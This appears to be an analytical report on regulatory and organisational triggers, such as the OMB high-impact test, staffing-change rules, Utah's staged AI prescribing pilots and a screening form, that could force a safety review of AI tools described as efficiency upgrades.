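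### The "high-impact" test for US federal agencies

In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined AI as "high-impact" when federal agencies use its output as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumed that certain uses meet this test, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and power grids.

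For high-impact uses, the memorandum required agencies to:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not work on it
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer a remedy or appeal to people it affects
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to comply, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not.

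An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots could also be exempt. The officer had to track waivers, report them to OMB and reassess them every year, and the agency had to publish a summary. These records make a waiver much easier to challenge than a decision that a system was never high-impact.

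The phrase "principal basis" is the test's weak point. If nobody reads the 932 inspection records that the sorting tool doesn't flag, its output is the only basis for leaving those pipes alone. But an official could still describe the tool as an aid that saves reading time, because an inspector makes the final decision on every record it flags. The test works only if the official also considers the records that nobody reads.

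M-25-21 is also easier to replace than a statute. It replaced a 2024 memorandum within three months of a change of president, and a later administration could replace it just as quickly.

### Machinery, management standards and bank models

Several older types of rule can also require a review of an AI tool. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers digital as well as physical changes to machines. Two voluntary standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO 45001 on health and safety at work, require organisations that adopt them to control changes. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued influential guidance on models in American banking.

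| Rule | What sets off a review | Who decides | Evidence kept | How an efficiency description could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and needs certain new protective measures | Whoever changes the machine | Technical file and declaration of conformity | "Shorter cycle time" leaves out that the machine moves faster near people |
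| ISO/IEC 42001 | A significant change, as well as set intervals | The organisation | Results of risk and impact assessments | The organisation calls an update minor |
| ISO 45001 | A planned change that affects health and safety at work | The organisation | Documents showing that it followed its process | The buyer sees saved hours and no effect on safety |
| 2011 bank guidance | Use of a "model" | The bank | List of models and validation reports | The bank calls the software a "tool" |

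The Machinery Regulation's test is based on a change's effects, but its threshold is high. Suppose a software update makes a robot arm work faster, and the arm now takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops, up from 0.48. A light beam 0.6 metres from the arm, which stops it when someone crosses, was far enough away before the update but is now too close. The risk has increased, but the change counts as substantial only if it requires either extra measures for stability or strength, or new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system. If moving the beam back is enough, the factory must still do that but may not need a new conformity assessment.

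The 2026 amendments also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028.

ISO 45001 has the broadest trigger of the four, but adopting it is voluntary. It explicitly includes changes to work organisation and the workforce, which the Chemical Safety Board has wanted OSHA to add to its own rule since 2007.

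The bank guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a system that calculates the chance that a borrower will default. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that summarises the borrower's application, because the output is text. A bank that classed the summariser as a "tool" could leave it off the list of models that independent staff must validate. Yet a summary that omits a missed payment could affect the loan decision as much as a wrong number would.

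### Consulting workers

European employers had to consult workers about new technology long before the AI Act. Directive 89/391, the EU's basic law on health and safety at work, requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technologies. The consultation must cover how the choice of equipment, the working conditions and the working environment will affect workers' safety and health.

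Where employees have elected a works council, section 90 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform the council in good time about planned working methods and processes, explicitly including the use of AI, and to discuss the effects on employees. Section 80 lets the council bring in an expert when it has to assess AI. The council can't veto a plan under section 90, but under section 87 the employer needs its agreement for technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A conciliation committee settles any deadlock over that agreement.

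Calling a tool an efficiency upgrade does much less to avoid this kind of trigger. A manager who says that a tool will save the planners six hours a week is saying that their work will change, which is what section 90 covers. The people consulted also know the work, so an inspector would probably ask who was going to read the other 932 records.

The stronger right does not always cover tools that staff choose to use themselves. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted its employer to block ChatGPT. Employees used the chatbot in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see their data and had not introduced a system that could monitor them. Consultation also focuses on employees, so it might not help a resident whose lift fault an AI tool has ranked too low, unless a member of staff happens to raise the problem.

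The AI Act leaves these rights intact. It expressly allows EU countries to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

### Tests of purpose and tests of effect

The AI Act's Annex III list classifies tools mainly by their purpose. The tests in the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 and the Machinery Regulation are based on what a change does. M-25-21 is closer to those two, since its test is based on what depends on the tool's output.

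A purpose test takes less work than an effect test and is more predictable. The supplier can apply it before selling the tool, and every customer gets the same answer. An effect test requires someone to work out how the tool will change a particular workplace, and two competent people may disagree. But a purpose test relies on the supplier's description of the tool, and suppliers usually benefit from a narrow one. The same tool can also be safe as a second reader and dangerous as a filter, and the supplier's description may be the same for both uses.

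There is a serious case for keeping compulsory review narrow. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments are mostly cosmetic. Parliament and the Council feared that the old definition of a safety component would classify more systems as high-risk than their risks justified. Making a rule broader also achieves little if nobody has time to follow it. In the NHS, the DCB0160 standard covers every digital health tool, yet compliance is poor.

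A narrow scope depends on people correctly predicting which uses will be dangerous and listing them. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only through a formal procedure. Until it does, a tool outside the list needs no review under these provisions, however much harm it might do. A narrow scope also gives suppliers a reason to describe their tools in ways that keep them off the list.

These arguments are easier to reconcile if every tool gets a short, broad check and only a few get a full review. If an organisation has 1,000 AI tools and a full review takes 100 hours, reviewing them all would take 100,000 hours. Spending ten minutes on each to find out what depends on its output, then fully reviewing the 30 that could injure someone, would take about 3,200. The short check should cover the tool's effects, since a description of its purpose may not mention them. The AI Act does something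 similar for safety components, where Article 6(1b) overrides a claim of "service efficiency". But it has no such override for a tool that qualifies as "preparatory" and then loses people's work histories.

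## Organisational triggers that could force a review

A ten-minute check of every AI tool works only if something prompts a person to do it. Managers who think of a tool as a time-saver are unlikely to ask for a safety check, so the prompt should not depend on anyone recognising a danger. It could be an event that the organisation already records for another reason, such as a purchase logged by the finance department or a new permission to change a system logged by the IT department.

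### Seven events that could prompt a check

| Event | What it catches | What it misses | How someone could evade it | Who would operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or renewal | New tools that cost money | Free trials, features a supplier switches on, staff's own chatbots | Put the tool inside a larger contract | Purchasing staff |
| New permission to write or control | Tools that can alter records, settings or live systems | Tools that only advise | Run the tool through an employee's account | IT staff or control engineers |
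| Removal or thinning of a human check | Filters, batch approvals, sample checks | Checks that fade as people come to trust the tool | Keep the check on paper but allow no time for it | The checkers' manager, with safety staff |
| Cut in staff or time that the tool justifies | Savings that depend on fewer people | Staff who keep their jobs but lose practice | Leave vacancies unfilled and never mention the tool | Personnel and finance staff |
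| Supplier's version change | Retrained models and new functions | Unannounced updates, drift in the data | Call the update maintenance | Whoever manages the contract |
| Pilot's end date | Trials that quietly became permanent | Harm during the trial | Keep extending the pilot | Whoever approved the pilot |
| Incident or near miss | Dangers that nobody foresaw | Errors that nobody notices | Record the cause as human error | Safety staff |

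A purchase is the easiest trigger to use, because the finance department can refuse to pay an invoice that has no completed review form. But triggers work better together, because a change that avoids one often sets off another. An AI scribe on a free trial involves no purchase, but it needs permission before it can write to patient records. A planner who asks a public chatbot to shorten an inspection checklist needs neither money nor permission, but the removal of checks can itself trigger a review.

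Permissions leave a reliable record only if each tool has its own account. A tool that works through an engineer's account needs no new permission, so nothing would prompt a check.

It is harder to say when an organisation has thinned a human check. A draft Utah law of 24 November 2026 has a useful definition, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, a clinician meaningfully reviews an AI system's output only by evaluating it for the particular patient before it takes effect, with the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not count:

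- looking at some of the outputs but not all of them
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying only that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- treating the clinician's silence as approval
- leaving the clinician with too heavy a workload, or too little time or information, to judge each output

Any organisation could adopt this list and require a safety review before replacing a full check with one of the five listed. Lack of time is the hardest of these to see, but a manager can estimate it from the rota. For example, a clinician with 30 minutes to check 20 draft notes has 90 seconds for each. The draft bill has no number yet, and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls it "not set in stone".

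Suppliers update their models too often for an organisation to do a full review each time. If an organisation had 100 AI tools and each changed five times a year, as GPT-4o did, reviewing all 500 updates at 100 hours each would occupy about 28 people full-time. An update should therefore trigger a standard test, and a full review only if the results get worse or the tool gains a new function.

Near misses with AI tools can look like ordinary work. A clinician who spots a wrong dose in a draft note will probably correct it without reporting it. A hospital could have software compare the drafts with the signed notes and count the corrections.

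No list of events will be complete. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a one-page OSHA-funded training document, recommends that every management of change (MOC) system have a category for anything that "feels" like a change but fits nowhere else. A manager can easily ignore this category, but it gives a worried employee a legitimate reason to ask for a check.

### Contra Costa County's staffing rule

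Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, requires its refineries and chemical plants to review certain staffing changes before making them. The requirement is part of an ordinance the county adopted in December 1998, and was already in place in 2007, when the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA for a similar national rule. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) explains how the review works.

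Three kinds of change trigger a review: fewer positions or people, a substantive increase in someone's duties, and a change in responsibilities. They must involve operations, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. The chapter does not mention AI, but an AI tool could lead to any of the three. A plant might cut a crew from four operators to three, have the remaining three also check the tool's output, or turn a planner who writes schedules into one who approves them. The industry guide attached to the chapter, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998), lists new technology and downsizing among the causes of organisational change. Fairfax also included contracting out among the staffing changes that can require MOC under OSHA's rule, and handing a task to a supplier's AI tool is similar.

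The plant must consult employees and their representatives as well as inform them. It must list the tasks each affected person actually does, because job descriptions are rarely complete. It must also state what the change is meant to achieve, why it should work and why it is necessary now. A manager could answer "to save money", but that answer would appear next to the list of affected tasks.

The guidance encourages plants to work out who would do what, and when, in an emergency. Suppose operators must complete four tasks within seven minutes, and the tasks take 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes. Three operators can finish in time if one does the two shortest tasks, but two operators need at least nine minutes. Using an AI assistant for record-keeping does not change this if all four tasks involve closing valves by hand.

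Managers can overrule the review team, but the records must clearly show that they did. The plant should then evaluate the change again, ideally within a year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association also suggests a readiness check just before the change, much like a pre-startup safety review.

Contra Costa County's rule has gaps that an employer could exploit. Staffing changes count as permanent only if they last more than 90 days, and the only temporary changes it expressly covers are preparations for strikes. A plant could therefore try a smaller crew for 80 days without this review. Each plant also writes its own criteria for when to start a review, and need not document the changes it screens out. The county has already had to widen the rule once, in 2006, when it added changes to maintenance and emergency response staffing, according to Contra Costa Health's guidance on human factors.

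It is unclear whether the ordinance has prevented accidents. The Senate HELP Committee, which deals with health and labour, heard testimony that after an accident in 2000, a year after the ordinance became law, no fixed facility had had another of similar impact. But in 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond and caused a fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* describes a serious gap in the city's and county's oversight of that kind of corrosion. The fire does not show that the ordinance's staffing reviews failed, because they are not designed to find thinning pipes. Such accidents are also rare, so a decade without one in a single county is not enough to show that the reviews worked.

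### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies try uses of AI that its rules would otherwise prevent, under temporary contracts called regulatory mitigation agreements. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs each one with the agency that regulates the activity. One participant, Nolla Health, has an AI system that prescribes acne creams to adults who have not had them before. It can prescribe only treatments approved in advance and cannot treat severe acne.

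ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each day's prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different details. In its account, two independent physicians approve each prescription at first, later reviews are weekly, and the final stage is a monthly check of at least 10 per cent. In both accounts, human checks are heaviest at the start. The office says a company can apply to move to the second stage only after physicians have agreed with at least 95 per cent of the AI system's decisions and the system has missed no "hard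 stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require the system to block the case or pass it to a person.

A 95 per cent rate of agreement with physicians means little by itself, because physicians also disagree with each other. An AI system that disagreed with physicians on 5 per cent of acne cases would be doing well if two physicians disagreed on 8 per cent, but badly if they disagreed on 1 per cent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore expects companies to publish both rates. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, so avoiding missed hard stops may be the more difficult condition.

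Sampling in the final stage would find common errors but could miss rare ones for months. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and two had the same serious fault, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner unless other safeguards were likely to catch the error.

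Another pilot shows why it matters how a threshold counts cases. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, and at first its physicians had to review 250 renewals in total before the system could move to the second stage. The office later changed this to 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4 per cent of renewals might have had only ten reviewed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents Doctronic's system partly as a time-saver, calling renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". The system still went through a staged review. The company needed relief from an existing rule, so it had to ask the state before it could start, whereas an office that wants to use a meeting summariser has no equivalent body to ask.

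Utah's contracts also use several of the seven events as triggers:

- A pilot lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. If nobody grants an extension, the relief ends automatically.
- Nolla may provide only the services in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).
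- The company must report a critical failure, data breach or severe injury to patients within 24 hours. The AI system then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

The final condition works only if the company can find enough physicians at a day's notice. Nolla's year-long pilot runs until October 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Which triggers have evidence behind them

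Nobody seems to have compared accident rates with and without any of the seven triggers. The available evidence for each is that some organisations already use a version of it, or that harm followed where it was missing.

| Trigger | Version already in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in staff or time | Contra Costa's rule | Fairly good: long use, and thin staffing at Texas City |
| New permission | Amazon's peer review for access to live systems | Fair: the Cost Explorer outage |
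| Pilot's end date | Utah's 12 months; four months for NHS scribes | Fair: refineries let temporary changes overrun |
| Incident or near miss | Utah's 24-hour rule | Fair: Anacortes had a warning in 1996 |
| Thinning of a human check | Utah's staged pilots | Limited: sound reasoning, but no results yet |
| Version change | The NHS standard DCB0160 | Mixed: the GPT-4o update did harm, but few NHS tools have the required documents |
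| Purchase | Budget and security checks, which rarely cover safety | A proposal only |

The purchase trigger ranks last, although it would be the simplest to enforce. A finance department can easily block a payment until a form is complete, but no case in the table shows that a safety question at that point would have prevented harm. The staffing trigger has the most evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from refineries and chemical plants. It is a reasonable guess that a staffing trigger would also work in a hospital, where staff have emergency duties too, but it may be of little use in an office.

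### A one-page screening form

Any of the seven events could prompt the same short form. It needs a list, kept by the safety staff, of tasks in which an error could injure someone or interrupt a service that people depend on. This "safety list" might include treating patients, inspecting pipes, responding to alarms and running a payment system. The form could have nine questions:

1. Which event prompted this form?
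2. Which version of the tool is running, and who can change it?
3. Does any task on the safety list use the tool's output, or rely on something the tool can alter?
4. Can the tool alter a record, setting or live system before a person approves that particular change?
5. Will people stop doing or checking something they do now, or check it later, less often or in less time?
6. Does the case for the tool count on fewer people or fewer hours?
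7. Who hears about it when the tool fails, who can switch it off, and could staff do the work without it tomorrow?
8. On what date does this approval end?
9. Does anything else about this feel like a change?

If the answer to question 3 is no, the tool goes into a register and needs no review. If it is yes, the tool gets a short hazard analysis when the answers to questions 4, 5 and 6 are all no, and a full review when any of them is yes. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft law would require hospitals to answer six questions in writing for every AI tool. Two of those resemble the questions here about versions and failures. The form and its cut-offs are an untested proposal.

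The table runs five cases through it.

| Case | 3. Safety list? | 4. Acts before approval? | 5. Less human work or checking? | 6. Fewer people or hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser for ordinary office meetings | No | No | Yes, nobody takes minutes | Yes, slightly | Register only |
| Scribe that saves notes directly to patient records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hospital adds appointments | Full review |
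| Coding agent that can change a live payment system | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a colleague checks each change first | Perhaps | Full review |
| Model that sets inspection intervals for gas pipes | Yes | No, a planner approves | Yes, fewer inspections | Yes, six hours a week | Full review |
| Supplier's silent update to the scribe | Yes | As before, unless it has new functions | Unknown | As before | Standard test first, if anyone notices |

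The meeting summariser does not trigger a review, even though it saves time and replaces a person's work, because no task on the safety list uses its summaries. It would trigger one if a chemical plant started using it for shift handovers. At CONDEA Vista, the night supervisor misunderstood a one-line instruction to use steam, and a summary that shortened "a short burst of steam" to "steam" could cause the same mistake. The register should therefore record which meetings the tool may summarise.

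Under the form, the scribe and the coding agent could also be introduced in ways that need less review. If the scribe could only draft notes, and clinicians had to approve each one before it entered the record, the answer to question 4 would be no. The scribe would still need a full review because clinicians would no longer write the notes themselves, but the review would have fewer dangers to consider. A short hazard analysis could be enough for the coding agent if it only proposed changes, a colleague checked each one as carefully as before, and the company did not plan on having fewer engineers.

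Without question 5, a reviewer might easily assume the inspection model is safe because a planner approves every schedule.

The form works least well for silent updates, because staff can't report a change they don't know about. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, but the hospital also needs a test that doesn't rely on the supplier. It could regularly run the same recorded practice consultations through the scribe and compare the notes. If 500 clinicians each saw 20 patients a day, a faulty version could produce 50,000 notes over a five-day week before a weekly test caught it. A nightly test would limit this to 10,000.

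### Who can stop a change

A completed form protects people only if someone can act on it. Line managers know the work and can often stop a tool within minutes, but they may have proposed it and may have already budgeted for the savings. Safety staff are more independent of the department, but they know less about each job and usually work for the same employer. An NHS clinical safety officer with 82 tools to assess can't know all of them well. The CSB advises companies to authorise changes at a level that matches the risk, so a department head might approve a summariser but not a filter for inspection records.

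Workers often know best what a tool will do to a job. In Contra Costa they can influence a decision but can't block it, and employers elsewhere may have to consult them by law. The Utah draft would give individuals more protection, because a hospital could not require staff to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. This would help a nurse who distrusts a tool, but the hospital could keep using it with everyone else. Workers may also judge a tool by their own interests, opposing a safe one because it threatens their jobs or welcoming a risky one because it spares them tedious work.

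Insurers could stop a change by refusing to cover it. Utah requires a company to have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related malpractice before it enrols its first patient, but also lets the company insure itself, so a rich company could avoid an insurer's questions. Still, an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to care about human checks. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which about 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after an AI system had flagged it. The figure was 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. An insurer might reasonably ask clinicians to read scans before the AI system does.

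Buyers can refuse a tool, and a large one such as the NHS may also be able to insist on notice of updates.

Regulators are the most independent of the company, though they are not always independent of the project. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April 2026 with concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board considered itself best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noting that physicians were still overseeing it.

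The board had medical expertise and had not signed the agreement, but physicians have a professional interest in who may prescribe. The office received monthly data from the company and could end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it had also approved the pilot, and its legal objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. Because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, letting the pilot continue was defensible. The board's objection would be stronger once those reviews stop, which is also when its agreement would be most valuable. The office has since begun taking proposals to a working group of the board. The office must still approve Doctronic's move to the second stage, but the board cannot veto it.

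Regulators may each see only part of the risk. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. A state waiver therefore doesn't settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

An organisation could let anyone who works with a tool pause it, but require someone outside the department to approve restarting it or reducing human checks. People who work with the tool are likely to notice a fault first, and a short pause usually causes little disruption, although a false alarm loses the time the tool would have saved. Independence matters more when deciding whether to restart the tool or reduce checks, because the pressure to save time is strongest then.

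Stopping some tools abruptly is dangerous in itself. Switching off an optimiser during a process upset could leave a distillation column to operators who have not run it by hand for months. The plant needs to decide in advance how to stop the tool safely, and operators need regular practice at running the column without it.
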